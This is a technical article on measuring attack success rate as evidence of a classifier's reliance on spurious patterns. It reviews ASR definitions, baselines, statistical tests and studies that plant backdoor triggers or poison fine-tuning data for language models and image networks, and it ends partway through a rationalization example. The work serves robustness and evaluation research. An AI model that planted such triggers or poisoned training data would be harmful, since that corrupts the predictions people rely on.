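# Attack success rate as evidence that a classifier relies on spurious patterns

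## Spurious patterns and how attack success rate is computed

A text classifier gives each text one label from a fixed set, such as "positive" or "negative" for a review, after training on texts that people have already labelled. Anything in the text that correlates with the label can raise the classifier's accuracy, whether or not it expresses the reviewer's opinion. *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* (Liu, Niu and colleagues, 2025) shows a beer review labelled positive for the beer's appearance, where the classifier predicts the label correctly using only a full stop from the review.

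That classifier consists of two neural networks trained together. The generator selects a fragment of the review, called the rationale, and the predictor receives only the rationale and assigns the label. If the generator happens to select full stops from positive reviews and something else from negative ones, the predictor can learn to treat a full stop as a sign of praise. Liu and colleagues call their example cherry-picked, so it illustrates the failure but doesn't show how common it is.

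An attack can test this suspicion by giving the predictor the full stops from negative reviews and counting how many reviews it labels positive. The attack success rate is the share of attacked inputs on which the classifier gives the label the attack aims for, or any wrong label if the attack has no target. The measure comes from computer security, where by 2004 spammers were adding innocent words to their messages to get past filters that had learned from examples. For someone defending a filter, a high rate is bad whatever the reason. Using the rate as evidence about what a classifier has learned is more demanding, because it requires knowing why the attack succeeded.

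### Correlation, reliance and exploitation

Three claims about the full stop are easy to confuse: that it correlates with the label in the data, that the model relies on it, and that an attacker can exploit it.

A spurious pattern is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but is not a reason for the label. The correlation is a property of the data alone. *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) defines a spurious correlation as an association between a class and an attribute, such as an image background, that also occurs in other classes and so does not determine the class. The paper attributes such correlations to data collection, which can leave too few examples to separate rival explanations, over-represent some groups, or introduce sampling noise. In one of its examples, metal tokens in chest X-rays differed between hospitals, and a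 network trained to recognise pneumonia used the tokens instead of signs of the disease.

No model is needed to check for a correlation of this kind. For words, a common measure is pointwise mutual information (PMI), which compares how often a word $w$ and a label $y$ occur together with how often they would do so by chance:

$$\mathrm{PMI}(w,y)=\log_2\frac{P(w,y)}{P(w)\,P(y)}$$

If half the reviews are positive, and a word appears in 30% of the positive ones and 10% of the negative ones, its PMI with "positive" is $\log_2(0.15/0.10)$, or about 0.58. A word with no connection to the label scores 0. Liu and colleagues call a pattern $T$ trivial when it is independent of the label $Y$ in the original dataset, meaning $P(Y\mid T)=P(Y)$. They treat the full stop as trivial because it is linked with praise only in the fragments that the generator selects. Finding no correlation between a pattern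 and the label in the dataset therefore doesn't show that the model ignores the pattern.

Reliance is a claim about the model. A classifier relies on a pattern if its output changes because the pattern is present or absent, with the evidence for the true label held fixed. Correlation in the data makes this possible but does not guarantee it. As Ye and colleagues explain, ordinary training minimises the average error and takes no account of which attributes are spurious, so a model will favour a spurious attribute when the correlation is strong and the attribute is easier to learn than the real evidence. Where the pattern is rare or hard to pick up, the model may never use it. Only an intervention can show which of these has happened: the same input with the pattern and without it. (Adding a pattern and removing one are different interventions, and they can give different answers.)

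A model can rely on a spurious pattern that an attack fails to exploit. Suppose that adding a full stop to a harsh review raises the model's estimated probability of "positive" from 5% to 20%. The model relies on the full stop, but the predicted label stays negative, so the attack fails. An attack can also succeed without a spurious pattern, because the edit changed the review's meaning or produced a text unlike anything in the training data.

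*Explanation-Guided Diagnosis of Machine Learning Evasion Attacks* (Amich and Eshete, 2021) examined this gap in malware and image classifiers. For each successful attack, it compared the features the attacker had altered with the features that explanation methods credited for the wrong label. On average per model, 45% of the adversarial inputs had only a weak link between the two, and 36% of the individual alterations pushed the prediction towards the true label. Explanation methods only approximate the model, so some of those weak links may be explanation errors. Even so, an overall success rate cannot identify which feature caused the misclassification.

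### The untargeted and the targeted rate

Let $f$ be the classifier, $x_i$ a clean input (an input before the attack changes it), $y_i$ its true label and $x_i'$ the same input after the attack. The bracket $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 when the statement inside is true and 0 otherwise. An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label, so over $N$ inputs its rate is

$$\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{untargeted}}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\left[f(x_i')\neq y_i\right]$$

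A targeted attack aims for one particular label $t$. Inputs that already belong to class $t$ have to stay out of the count:

$$\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{targeted}}=\frac{\sum_i \mathbf{1}\left[y_i\neq t \,\wedge\, f(x_i')=t\right]}{\sum_i \mathbf{1}\left[y_i\neq t\right]}$$

*Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* (2019) defines the targeted rate this way, but *Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-Based Radio Frequency Fingerprint Identification* (2025), which studies networks that recognise a transmitter by its signal, divides by all test signals in the targeted case as well. With ten classes of equal size and a perfect classifier, an attack that does nothing would score 10% on that formula, because a tenth of the signals already belong to the target class. When there are only two classes and all the attacked inputs come from one of them, the targeted and untargeted rates are equal, because only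 one wrong label is possible.

Both formulas compare the new prediction with the label of the clean input. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino et al., 2026) presents two alternatives alongside this definition. An attack can count as successful if the prediction changes, $f(x')\neq f(x)$, or if the prediction is wrong for the attacked input, $f(x')\neq c(x')$, where $c$ gives the true label. The three definitions agree whenever the model classified the clean input correctly and the edit doesn't change the true label. Faint changes to pixels nearly always preserve the true label, but edits to text do so much less reliably. For example, putting "not" in front of "good" makes a review less favourable, so a model that now answers "negative" is correct, but the formulas above still record a successful attack.

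### Which inputs go in the denominator

An attacker might insert a trigger into each of 1,000 inputs of class 0, such as negative reviews. A trigger is a fixed word, token string or image element added to many inputs to cause one target label, here class 1. Before the attack, the model misclassifies 100 of the reviews as class 1. After the attack, it classifies 460 as class 1, including 85 of the original 100.

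| | Class 0 after the attack | Class 1 after the attack | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class 0 before the attack | 525 | 375 | 900 |
| Class 1 before the attack | 15 | 85 | 100 |
| Total | 540 | 460 | 1,000 |

Over all inputs the attack success rate is 460 of 1,000, or 46%. Many researchers count only the inputs that the model classified correctly before the attack:

$$\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{correct}}=\frac{\sum_i \mathbf{1}\left[f(x_i)=y_i \,\wedge\, f(x_i')\neq y_i\right]}{\sum_i \mathbf{1}\left[f(x_i)=y_i\right]}$$

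That gives 375 of 900, or 41.7%. *SoundBreak* (2026), which attacks models that take in sound, images and text, explains that without this restriction, errors the model was already making would inflate the rate. *Does Reasoning Mitigate Backdoor Attacks?* (2026) applies the same restriction to both its targeted and untargeted formulas. If the rate were computed over all inputs, an attack that changes nothing would have a 40% "success rate" against a model with 60% accuracy.

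*SAIPAS* (2025), a paper on recognizing targets in radar images, uses "fooling rate", "attack success rate" and "error rate" interchangeably for the rate over correctly classified inputs. *TextDecepter* (2020) defines "attack success rate" as the accuracy before the attack minus the accuracy after it. In the example, accuracy falls from 90% to 54%, which gives a rate of 36%. The same experiment can therefore yield 46%, 41.7% or 36%, and all three definitions appear in print under the same name.

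The link between the rate and the fall in accuracy is simple algebra. Write $e$ for the error rate on clean inputs, $r$ for the share of correct predictions that the attack spoils, and $s$ for the share of wrong predictions that it happens to repair. Then

$$\text{rate over all inputs}=(1-e)\,r+e\,(1-s)$$

$$\text{fall in accuracy}=(1-e)\,r-e\,s$$

Here $e$ is 0.10, $r$ is 0.417 and $s$ is 0.15. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues give a simpler relation, in which accuracy after the attack equals clean accuracy times $(1-r)$. It holds in their set-up because they attack only the inputs that the model classified correctly and count the rest as wrong. For the table above, it would give 52.5%, but the actual accuracy after the attack is 54% because the trigger happened to move 15 misclassified reviews to the correct class.

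Those accidental repairs matter when a paper reports only accuracies. Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, report that one short trigger lowered a sentiment model's accuracy on positive reviews from 86.2% to 29.1%. The attack success rate over all these reviews is therefore 70.9%. The rate over correctly classified reviews could be anywhere from 66% to 82%, depending on how many earlier errors the trigger repaired, and the two accuracies are not enough to narrow that range.

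### What a rate must be compared with

A success rate of 46% needs a baseline to be interpreted. The obvious one is the error rate on clean inputs, here 10%, which leaves an excess of 36 points. *Resurrecting Trust in Facial Recognition* (2022) made this comparison for attacks that use a patch to make a face-recognition system identify the attacker as someone else. Models with untampered training data identified photographs of the attacker without the patch as the target person about as often as the tampered versions of AlexNet did. The paper attributes those successes to ordinary misclassification.

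Counting only correctly classified inputs makes the clean error rate zero by construction, but the attack success rate can still be above zero when the edit contains no pattern the model relies on. Suppose an edit flips 5% of the model's predictions at random, in either direction. Of the 900 correct predictions, 45 become wrong, and of the 100 wrong ones, 5 become correct. The attack success rate over correctly classified inputs is therefore 5%.

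A control pattern separates the effect of the trigger from the effect of disturbing the text at all. It is an insertion of the same size and kind as the trigger but with no link to the target label. If the trigger is a word, the control might be an equally common word, in the same position, that occurs equally often with both labels. Suppose the control puts 160 of the 1,000 reviews in the example in class 1. Disturbing the text then accounts for 6 of the 36 points, and the other 30 are due to this particular trigger.

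Controls of this sort have a fairly long history. *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (2017) studied attackers who add doctored examples to the training data so that a secret pattern, the key, later produces a label of their choice. The paper also measures success "with a wrong key" and holds that a good attack should score 0% on this measure. For the attack itself, a prediction counted only if the model gave it a probability above 0.85, but the wrong-key rate had no threshold, so even low-confidence errors counted against the method. In a reading-comprehension task, Wallace and colleagues inserted the answer they wanted the model to give without the trigger words around it, and success rates were substantially lower.

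One can instead keep the trigger and change the model. In *Rethink the Evaluation for Attack Strength of Backdoor Attacks*, Shen, Jiang and colleagues (2022) tested triggers on two versions of each text classifier, one trained on doctored data and one on clean data. With a simple inserted trigger, the attack success rate on a sentiment classifier was 100% for the doctored model and 8.92% for the clean one, as one would hope. Other triggers rewrite the whole sentence in a certain style. When texts from a hate-speech dataset were rewritten as poetry, the doctored model gave the target label 90.04% of the time, and the clean model, which had never seen the trigger, did so 88.55% of the time. Almost none of the doctored model's success therefore came from the planted pattern. Some rewritten sentences were unlike the training data (21.1% in a test on film reviews), and in others the rewriting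 had changed the true label.

Shen and colleagues propose reporting the difference between the two rates, which is 91 points in one case and 1.5 in the other. When nobody planted the pattern, there is no untampered version of the model to compare with. The nearest equivalent would be a second model trained on data with the correlation removed, but this is expensive and requires already knowing what to remove. Most studies therefore have to rely on the control pattern.

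The comparison most open to misuse is with the rate expected from random labels. With $k$ classes of equal size, a model that answers at random gives an untargeted rate of $(k-1)/k$ and a targeted rate of $1/k$, both 50% when there are two classes. Liu and colleagues took a rate of around 50% in their beer-review experiment as close to random classification, and hence as a sign that the predictor had not learned the trivial patterns. This is reasonable in their design because the predictor sees only the fragment that an attacker network selected, and if that fragment is unrelated to the label, the predictor has no other information to use. In the example of the 1,000 reviews, the classifier still sees the rest of the text, so a pattern without effect should leave the rate near 10%. Comparing the 46% rate with 50% would therefore make a powerful trigger look harmless.

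Even in a design like that of Liu and colleagues, 50% is an average over the two classes. A classifier that labels every uninformative fragment "positive" has an attack success rate of 100% on negative reviews and 0% on positive ones. Its average is 50% even though its answers aren't random, so papers should report the rate for each class separately.

### Testing whether the difference could be chance

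Since each review appears twice, with and without the trigger, the right test is a paired one. The 525 reviews that were right both times and the 85 that were wrong both times carry no information about the direction of change. That leaves 390 reviews whose label flipped, 375 towards class 1 and 15 back towards class 0. If the trigger had no tendency either way, each flip would be like the toss of a fair coin, and one would expect about 195 in each direction with a standard deviation of just under 10. The observed 375 lies 18 standard deviations above that. McNemar's test, the standard form of this comparison, gives

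$$\chi^2=\frac{(375-15)^2}{375+15}\approx 332$$

with one degree of freedom, which puts the probability of such a result by chance below $10^{-70}$. A more useful figure is the 95% confidence interval for the excess over clean inputs, which runs from about 33 to 39 points.

Running the same test against the control requires knowing how many reviews flipped under both insertions, which can't be determined from the totals of 460 and 160. But whatever the overlap, 300 more reviews went to class 1 with the trigger than with the control, so the statistic must lie between 145 (if no review flipped under both) and 300 (if all 160 reviews that flipped under the control also flipped under the trigger). Even 145 is far too large to attribute to chance.

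Missing records create more uncertainty when the control's rate is computed over correctly classified inputs. If the control's 160 errors include all 100 original errors, only 60 of the 900 correct predictions went wrong, a rate of 6.7%. If they include none of the original errors, the rate is 17.8%. The trigger's rate over these 900 inputs therefore exceeds the control's by between 24 and 35 percentage points. A study can avoid this uncertainty by storing the prediction for every input under every condition, since those predictions cannot be recovered later from totals alone.

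The test excludes only sampling noise in these 1,000 reviews. It doesn't show whether the trigger changed their meaning or whether the control was well chosen. It also assumes that nobody used the same reviews to find the trigger.

### Choosing a trigger on one split and scoring it on another

Researchers usually try hundreds or thousands of candidate triggers and keep the one with the highest measured success rate, which is partly luck. Suppose 1,000 candidate words all have a true success rate of 10%, and each is tested on the same 100 reviews. The measured rates will scatter around 10% with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, and the highest will be around 20%. That word will look about twice as effective as it is. If every word were tested on 1,000 reviews instead, the highest rate would still be about 13%.

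The remedy is to choose the trigger on one part of the data and score it on another, so that chance success during the search doesn't inflate the score. Wallace and colleagues generated their triggers on a development set and evaluated them on the test set. For SQuAD, a reading-comprehension benchmark whose test set is not public, they held out 2,000 training examples for the search and scored the triggers on the development set. *Does Reasoning Mitigate Backdoor Attacks?* likewise reserves 20% of the training samples for choosing models and comparing variants of the attack, and uses the test set only for the final figures. The control pattern should also be chosen on separate data, because a researcher who picks the weakest of many controls on the scoring data will overstate how far the trigger's success rate exceeds the control's.

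Wallace and colleagues also barred all words in a sentiment lexicon from the search. Otherwise, a search for words that make a sentiment model predict "positive" would find "amazing", which is a legitimate reason to predict "positive". Testing on a fresh split would not have caught this, since "amazing" works just as well on new reviews.

A separate source of inflation arises when the attacker may try many triggers on each input and counts a success if any one of them works. If each try succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in $K$ tries is

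$$1-(1-p)^K$$

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, calculate this for attacks on language models. If each try succeeds with probability $p=0.01$, then $K=392$ independent tries give a success rate of 98%. Independence is a simplifying assumption, since repeating the same text doesn't help against a classifier that always gives it the same label, and similar triggers tend to fail together. Even so, more tries generally raise the success rate, and testing on a fresh split does not remove this effect because the many tries are part of the attack itself.

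Their wider argument is that an attack success rate estimates an underlying probability, and that two rates are comparable only if the underlying probabilities are comparable and each study measures its own properly. They say that comparing a one-try rate with a best-of-many rate is like comparing two-year survival under one drug with three-year survival under another. In a trigger search, the control must therefore have as many tries as the attack. *Sparse vs Contiguous Adversarial Pixel Perturbations in Multimodal Models* (2024) does this for attacks that alter a few pixels. The attack uses an evolutionary search with 300 candidates in each of 100 rounds, and the baseline draws the same number of candidates at random. With 100 images per condition, though, a rate near 50% has a standard error of 5 points, so a modest gap between the search and the baseline could be due to chance.

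### Three meanings of "practical setting"

Papers often say that an attack works in a practical setting, which can mean at least three things. Liu and colleagues say that their attack success rates give evidence of spurious correlations in "practical scenarios". They mean that the models were trained on real beer reviews, whereas earlier parts of the paper use a toy example and theory. Such a result shows that the problem is not an artefact of invented data, but it does not show whether anyone outside the laboratory could exploit it.

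"Practical" can also mean that nobody planted the pattern. Much of the research on triggers plants a pattern in the training data, which lets researchers know what the model should have learned. An unplanted trigger that works on a normally trained model is called a natural backdoor. The face-recognition study above used photographs of real people with an artificial patch, so it was practical only in the sense of using real data. Liu and colleagues used real data and planted nothing, so their experiment was practical in both senses.

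The third situation is a system in use that outsiders can only query. Amich and Eshete describe how security researchers distinguish white-box attacks, in which the attacker can see the model's architecture and weights, from black-box attacks, in which the attacker submits altered inputs one after another and sees the labels the model returns. Liu and colleagues' attacker network does not meet the condition of query-only access, because they trained it against the predictor it attacks.

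Studies often approach the third situation through transfer, the success of an attack on a model other than the one it was built for. In a task that asks whether one sentence follows from another, Wallace and colleagues built triggers with two models and tested them on a third, which they call a black box. The search did not use the third model, but it was a research model trained on the same public dataset as the other two, and it had to give an answer every time. A deployed system may not have to answer when its confidence is low. The 2017 study with the wrong keys used a threshold of 0.85 because security-critical systems often require a minimum confidence, and it recorded everything below that as "not sure". An attack that pushes just over half of inputs barely across the boundary between two classes would have a high success rate in the laboratory but might achieve very little against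 a system with such a threshold.

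## Planted patterns, where the model's reliance is known

An attack success rate is useful evidence only if it is high when a classifier relies on a pattern and low when it doesn't. With ordinary data, nobody knows in advance whether the classifier relies on a given pattern, so researchers can check the measure by planting one. They add something meaningless, such as a date, to training examples of one class and train the classifier. Then they add the same thing to test inputs of every class. In test inputs from the other classes, the date matches one label and the text matches another.

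The experimenters know the correlation exactly. If half the reviews are positive and only positive ones contain a date, the PMI of "date" and "positive" is $\log_2(1/0.5)=1$, the highest possible value for that label. The PMI is the same whether a date appears in every positive review or in one out of a hundred, but a model gains far more from learning the pattern in the first case. Networks failed to learn some of the planted patterns described below.

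### One date per review

In *LoRA Users Beware*, Mateos Salles, Goyal and colleagues (2025) planted patterns in the data used to fine-tune language models with Low-Rank Adaptation (LoRA). LoRA leaves a pretrained model's weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional weights, and the rank determines how many. For a 1,000 by 1,000 weight matrix, LoRA trains 2,000 weights at rank 1 and 128,000 at rank 64, while full fine-tuning would train all one million.

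Most of the models had between 22 million and 8 billion parameters and came from the Snowflake Arctic, OpenELM and Llama 3 families. The four datasets were IMDB film reviews (two classes), financial texts (three), multiple-choice questions (five) and short biographies labelled by occupation (28). The researchers planted a date, a country name or an HTML tag at the start of the text, at the end or at a random position. They inserted one item or enough to equal 5% or 10% of the text's length, and altered 25%, 50%, 75% or all of the training examples in one class.

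The simplest result comes from rank-64 models trained on data in which every review of one class contained a single date. The researchers then inserted a date into all 25,000 test reviews.

| Model | Predicted class 0 | Predicted class 1 | Increase in the planted class over the base model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 14,003 (56.0%) | 10,997 (44.0%) | |
| Date planted in class 0 | 24,686 (98.7%) | 314 (1.3%) | 42.7 points |
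| Date planted in class 1 | 512 (2.0%) | 24,488 (98.0%) | 54.0 points |

The dates control nearly every prediction, and the increases of 43 and 54 points they produced were 97% and 96% of the largest possible. The base model already put 56% of the reviews in class 0, so the first increase could not have exceeded 44 points, and the second could not have exceeded 56.

These shares include reviews that already belonged to the target class, so they are not attack success rates. The IMDB test set has 12,500 reviews of each class. With the date planted in class 0, the model put 314 reviews in class 1, so it misclassified at least 12,186 of the 12,500 class-1 reviews, a targeted rate of at least 97.5%. With the date planted in class 1, the targeted rate is at least 95.9%.

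The totals are much weaker evidence about the base model. It put at least 1,503 class-1 reviews (12%) in class 0, and possibly far more, since a model that guessed at random would also split the reviews roughly in half. The table doesn't specify whether the base model had been fine-tuned on unaltered reviews. The two planted models give a cleaner comparison. Both were tested on reviews that each contained one date, but the date had accompanied a different class in each model's training. One model put 98.7% of the reviews in class 0 and the other put 2.0% there. Inserting a date does not by itself favour either class that strongly, so each model serves as a control for the other.

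Here the attack success rate detects reliance that was almost certainly present. But this is an easy case, because the model could reach perfect training accuracy using only the date, which appeared in every training review of one class and in no others.

### Adapter rank under light and heavy injection

Mateos Salles and colleagues also asked whether a higher rank makes a model more or less dependent on the planted item. They used a different measure, the gap between accuracy on clean test texts and accuracy on a test set altered in the same way as the training data, where the planted item appears only in texts of the class it predicts. A model that uses the item does better on the altered set, and the gap indicates how much it gains. The table gives the gap in percentage points for a 335-million-parameter Snowflake model on IMDB, with half the reviews of one class altered.

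| Rank | One country name | One HTML tag | One date | Countries, 10% of length | HTML tags, 10% of length | Dates, 10% of length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.74 | 4.21 | 8.25 | 9.91 | 11.54 |
| 16 | 2.07 | 1.79 | 4.07 | 4.40 | 4.72 | 4.58 |
| 32 | 2.91 | 2.45 | 3.82 | 4.16 | 4.54 | 4.25 |
| 64 | 3.00 | 2.84 | 3.62 | 3.92 | 4.26 | 3.95 |

The gap grows with rank when the planted pattern is a single country name or HTML tag, and shrinks with rank when injection is heavy. Single dates are an exception on this model, with a gap that falls slightly as rank rises. The researchers conclude that a higher rank increases reliance on a weak planted signal and reduces reliance on a strong one. Their explanation is that a low-rank adapter has too little capacity to memorise a weak pattern, while a high-rank one has enough to learn the real task alongside a strong pattern.

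The second half of that conclusion is less secure than the first, because the gap also depends on how well the model does without the planted item. Suppose there are $k$ classes, a share $q$ of the target class carries the item, the model labels a share $r$ of that class correctly without it, and the item corrects a share $a$ of the remaining errors. The accuracy here is balanced, meaning that it averages the accuracies of the individual classes, so

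$$\text{gap}=\frac{q\,(1-r)\,a}{k}$$

provided the item never spoils a correct answer in its own class. On IMDB, with $k=2$ and $q=0.5$, the gap cannot exceed 25 points. Now take two models that both assign the target class to every review containing the item, so that $a=1$ and an attack would succeed every time. If the first recognises 20% of the target class without the item and the second recognises 84%, their gaps are 20 points and 4 points. The second model is better at the task but just as easy to manipulate.

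Something like this may explain the results for heavy injection. At rank 1, the smallest Snowflake model's gap fell from 20.14 points after 500 training steps to 5.27 after 30,000, while at rank 64 it fell from 6.97 to 4.34. Longer training would produce that pattern if the model was learning to read reviews, whether or not it also stopped using the dates. On the five-class questions the gap can't exceed about 10 points, and the same model reached 10.04 at ranks 16 and 32, which is the maximum apart from rounding. It apparently chose the target answer almost always when the planted item was present and almost never when it was absent. Determining whether a higher rank protects a model would require measuring the attack success rate at each rank, with the item inserted into texts of the other classes.

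Models trained with full fine-tuning instead of LoRA are also vulnerable. On IMDB, their gaps ranged from 1.46 to 14.79 points, and the gap for the 3-billion-parameter OpenELM model was larger than at any LoRA rank in the heavy-injection results.

*When Efficiency Enables Shortcuts*, an undergraduate thesis by Mateos Salles (2026), brings this work together. It keeps the claims about single tokens and about rank, and adds a theoretical argument for the claim about rank. It also narrows the scope. Models of the CLIP type, which learn by matching images with captions, resisted the planted patterns during LoRA fine-tuning. Mateos Salles attributes this to their training objective, which penalises the use of the planted feature. Patterns planted in prompt examples, with no further training, also did not produce a consistent shortcut. The thesis's claim about cleaning the data is slightly weaker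 than that of the 2025 abstract, which states that no existing checker can sanitise a dataset. The thesis concludes that neither paraphrasing nor grammar correction does so reliably.

### When the planted items are mostly gone

If the attack success rate measures reliance, it should fall when the planted items are removed from the training data. Mateos Salles and colleagues tested this by fully fine-tuning DistilBERT, a small language model, on short film reviews with one planted item each. They inserted the items into clean test reviews and counted how often this moved the prediction away from the true label, which they call the manipulation success rate. The rate was 50.1% for models trained on the reviews with planted items. It fell to 18.8% when another language model first paraphrased the training reviews, which left the item in only 3% to 21% of them.

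The direction is as expected, but both figures are hard to interpret. If the researchers inserted the item for one class into all test reviews, half of those reviews already had the target label, so 50.1% would mean that the attack succeeded on nearly every review it could change. If they inserted the item for the opposite class into each review, 50.1% would mean that it succeeded about half the time. They report rates of up to 85.2% for planted names that usually survived paraphrasing. A rate that high would be impossible under the first procedure if the classifier was reasonably accurate.

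The 18.8% manipulation success rate lacks a baseline. DistilBERT misclassified 20.3% of ordinary test reviews after training on the originals and 23.9% after training on paraphrases. If the success rate includes reviews that the model would have misclassified anyway, 18.8% is no evidence of remaining reliance. If it counts only changed predictions, it still needs to be compared with the rate for a control pattern.

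### A few images among 60,000

In an earlier paper, *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks*, Yang, Chou and Chaudhuri (2022) studied how rare a planted pattern can be before a network stops learning it. They used MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion (items of clothing), each with 60,000 training images, and CIFAR10 (photographs of animals and vehicles), with 50,000. They added a fixed pattern to between 1 and 5,000 training images of one class (at most 1,000 for CIFAR10). Some patterns were small marks and others were random noise spread over the whole image.

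Their measure uses the probability that the network gives to the target class instead of the predicted label. Let $p_t(x_i)$ be that probability for test image $x_i$, and $p_t(x_i')$ the probability after adding the pattern. The spurious score is the share of test images for which the probability rises by more than a threshold $\epsilon$:

$$\text{spurious score}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\left[p_t(x_i')-p_t(x_i)>\epsilon\right]$$

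They set $\epsilon$ to one divided by the number of classes, which is 0.1 for these datasets, and trained five networks for each condition. With the strongest noise pattern, the score was significantly higher with three altered images than with none, on all three datasets and for both target classes they tried. Three images are 0.005% of a training set of 60,000. The change was not visible in ordinary test accuracy, which on CIFAR10 stayed between 87.6% and 89.3% across all their networks.

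Yang and colleagues also measured accuracy on test images of the other classes after adding the pattern. One minus this accuracy is the untargeted attack success rate on those images. Even for networks trained without altered images, this rate was above the ordinary error rate, especially with strong noise, because the noise made the images harder to recognise. It began to rise further only when the training set contained around 10 to 100 altered images. With three to ten, therefore, the score could show that a network had learned the pattern while the number of wrong labels barely changed. The researchers likewise note that such changes can be too subtle to observe in backdoor studies, which use predicted labels.

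The networks did not learn every planted pattern. Simple fully connected networks learned the correlation for one of the small marks from fewer than 100 altered images, and a convolutional network needed slightly more. The deeper ResNet and VGG16 networks did not learn the small marks. Larger patterns were easier to learn, and the correlation between a pattern's average size and its average score was between 0.84 and 0.98, depending on the dataset. A low attack success rate for a small mark would have correctly reflected the ResNets' lack of reliance on it, even though the mark predicted the label perfectly in the training data.

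A learned pattern was also hard to remove. After training networks on data with noise patterns in up to 100 images, the researchers deleted those images and continued training for another 70 epochs (passes through the data), but the scores stayed about the same. A network retrained this way therefore can't serve as a study's comparison model in place of one trained on clean data from the start.

### How label counts miss weak reliance

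A label changes only when the target class becomes more probable than the class that was ahead. Suppose a planted date multiplies the odds of "positive" by 7.4 in every review. Here is what happens to three harsh reviews that the classifier labels with different degrees of certainty.

| Probability of "positive" without the date | With the date | Increase | Predicted label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6.9% | 5.9 points | Stays negative |
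| 10% | 45.1% | 35.1 points | Stays negative |
| 30% | 76.0% | 46.0 points | Becomes positive |

The classifier relies on the date equally in all three reviews, but only the third counts as a successful attack. If 1,000 harsh reviews consist of 900 like the first, 80 like the second and 20 like the third, the date shifts the output for every review, but the attack success rate is 2% and the spurious score with a threshold of 10 points is 10%.

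The attack success rate is thus the share of inputs for which the push from the pattern is larger than the margin, meaning the lead of the true class over the target class. An accurate review classifier will have larger margins, and so a lower rate, than a poor one with the same dependence on dates. In the linear model that Yang and colleagues analyse, adding the pattern shifts the output by the same amount for every input. The spurious score is therefore always 0 or 1, while accuracy on patterned inputs varies with how far they lie from the decision boundary.

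The spurious score ignores increases below its threshold, such as the one in the first review. The rule of one divided by the number of classes would set the threshold at 50 points for a two-class sentiment model, and the score would miss all three reviews, including the one whose label flipped. A study with access to probabilities can avoid choosing a threshold by reporting each input's change in log-odds (the logarithm of the odds) alongside the success rate. In the example, this change is 2 for every review.

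Reliance too weak to change the predicted label can still reveal training data. Yang and colleagues cite a face classifier whose training set contained a photograph of Tony Blair against a pink background. The classifier gave "Tony Blair" a higher probability for any picture with a pink background, so someone who noticed this could infer that the training data included such a photograph.

### Planted patterns and ordinary data

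All these experiments test whether a measure can detect reliance. They can't show how often classifiers trained on ordinary data rely on spurious patterns, because the experimenters chose how many examples to alter.

Mateos Salles and colleagues provide some indirect evidence on that question. For each word in their four unaltered datasets, they calculated how uncertain the label remains when the word is present. They found few or no words that came close to determining the label. Single words as informative as their planted dates must therefore be rare in those datasets, at least among words that occur in 50 or more texts. They left out rarer words, and the image experiments suggest that a network can learn from far fewer than 50 examples, though the same numbers may not apply to text.

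Yang and colleagues came somewhat closer to ordinary conditions with NICO++, a collection of photographs labeled by both object and setting, such as autumn or water. They removed all training images with a certain setting, then put back a few that showed one kind of object. They then counted how many images of other objects in that setting the network assigned to that object's class. Putting back ten photographs, less than 0.02% of the training data, significantly changed the count in five of nine trials. Predicted labels were therefore sensitive enough in this experiment to reveal the effect of a rare pattern. The settings were real features of the photographs, but the researchers created the perfect link between a setting and one object.

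Patterns in ordinary data are usually less strongly correlated with the label than planted ones. If 60% of the reviews containing a word are positive and 40% negative, the word is much less useful for predicting the label than a date that appears only in positive reviews, and a measure that detects reliance on the date may well miss reliance on the word. The planted experiments also skip the step of finding a candidate pattern, which an ordinary dataset requires, because the researchers already know what to insert.

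## A trained attacker on beer reviews with no known spurious pattern

Liu and colleagues trained a neural network, the attacker, to search for candidate patterns by selecting fragments of a review that the predictor misclassifies. Their main experiments used a public benchmark of beer reviews from BeerAdvocate, in a version that earlier researchers had cleaned of spurious correlations by hand. They argue that if the predictor still relies on meaningless fragments, the correlation must come from the way the networks select text.

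### The generator and the predictor

Rationalization, a design from 2016, pairs a generator with a predictor to make a classifier that shows the evidence for each prediction. The generator reads the whole review $X$ and gives each word a mask value of 1 (keep) or 0 (hide). Multiplying the review by the mask $M$, word by word, produces the rationale $Z=M\odot X$.

The training data contain a label for each review but no marked fragments, so the generator has to learn indirectly what to select. Both networks adjust their weights to reduce the cross-entropy, a penalty that grows as the predictor gives the true label a lower probability. Selecting a fragment that helps the predictor therefore lowers the penalty for the generator as well. Two further penalties keep the rationales short and readable:

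$$\Omega(M)=\lambda_1\left|\frac{\lVert M\rVert_1}{l}-s\right|+\lambda_2\sum_{t=2}^{l}\left|M_t-M_{t-1}\right|$$

Here $l$ is the number of words in the review and $s$ is the share of them that the generator should select, which Liu and colleagues set to 10%, 20% or 30% for the beer reviews. The first penalty pushes the selected share towards $s$. The second counts the switches between kept and hidden words, so it favours unbroken passages over scattered words.

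One attraction of this design is certification of exclusion, the field's term for a guarantee that words outside the rationale did not contribute to the prediction, because the predictor never receives them. Those words can still influence the prediction indirectly, since the generator processes every word and its choice of fragment can carry information about the label.

### A correlation created by selection

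A trivial pattern is independent of the label $Y$ in the dataset, but the predictor doesn't train on the dataset as a whole. It trains on pairs of fragment and label that a particular generator $g$ has chosen, and among those pairs a trivial pattern $t_+$ can still satisfy

$$P(Y=1\mid Z=t_+,g)>P(Y=1)$$

Variables that are independent in the dataset may not be independent given the generator. According to Liu and colleagues, earlier work overlooked this by treating the selected pairs as a fair sample of the data.

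A hypothetical example with full stops shows how large the effect can be. In a dataset of 1,000 positive and 1,000 negative reviews, each containing at least one full stop and one comma, a full stop has a PMI of 0 with "positive". Suppose the generator selects one punctuation mark from each review, as follows.

| Selected fragment | From positive reviews | From negative reviews | Share positive |
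|---|---|---|---|
| Full stop | 900 | 100 | 90% |
| Comma | 100 | 900 | 10% |

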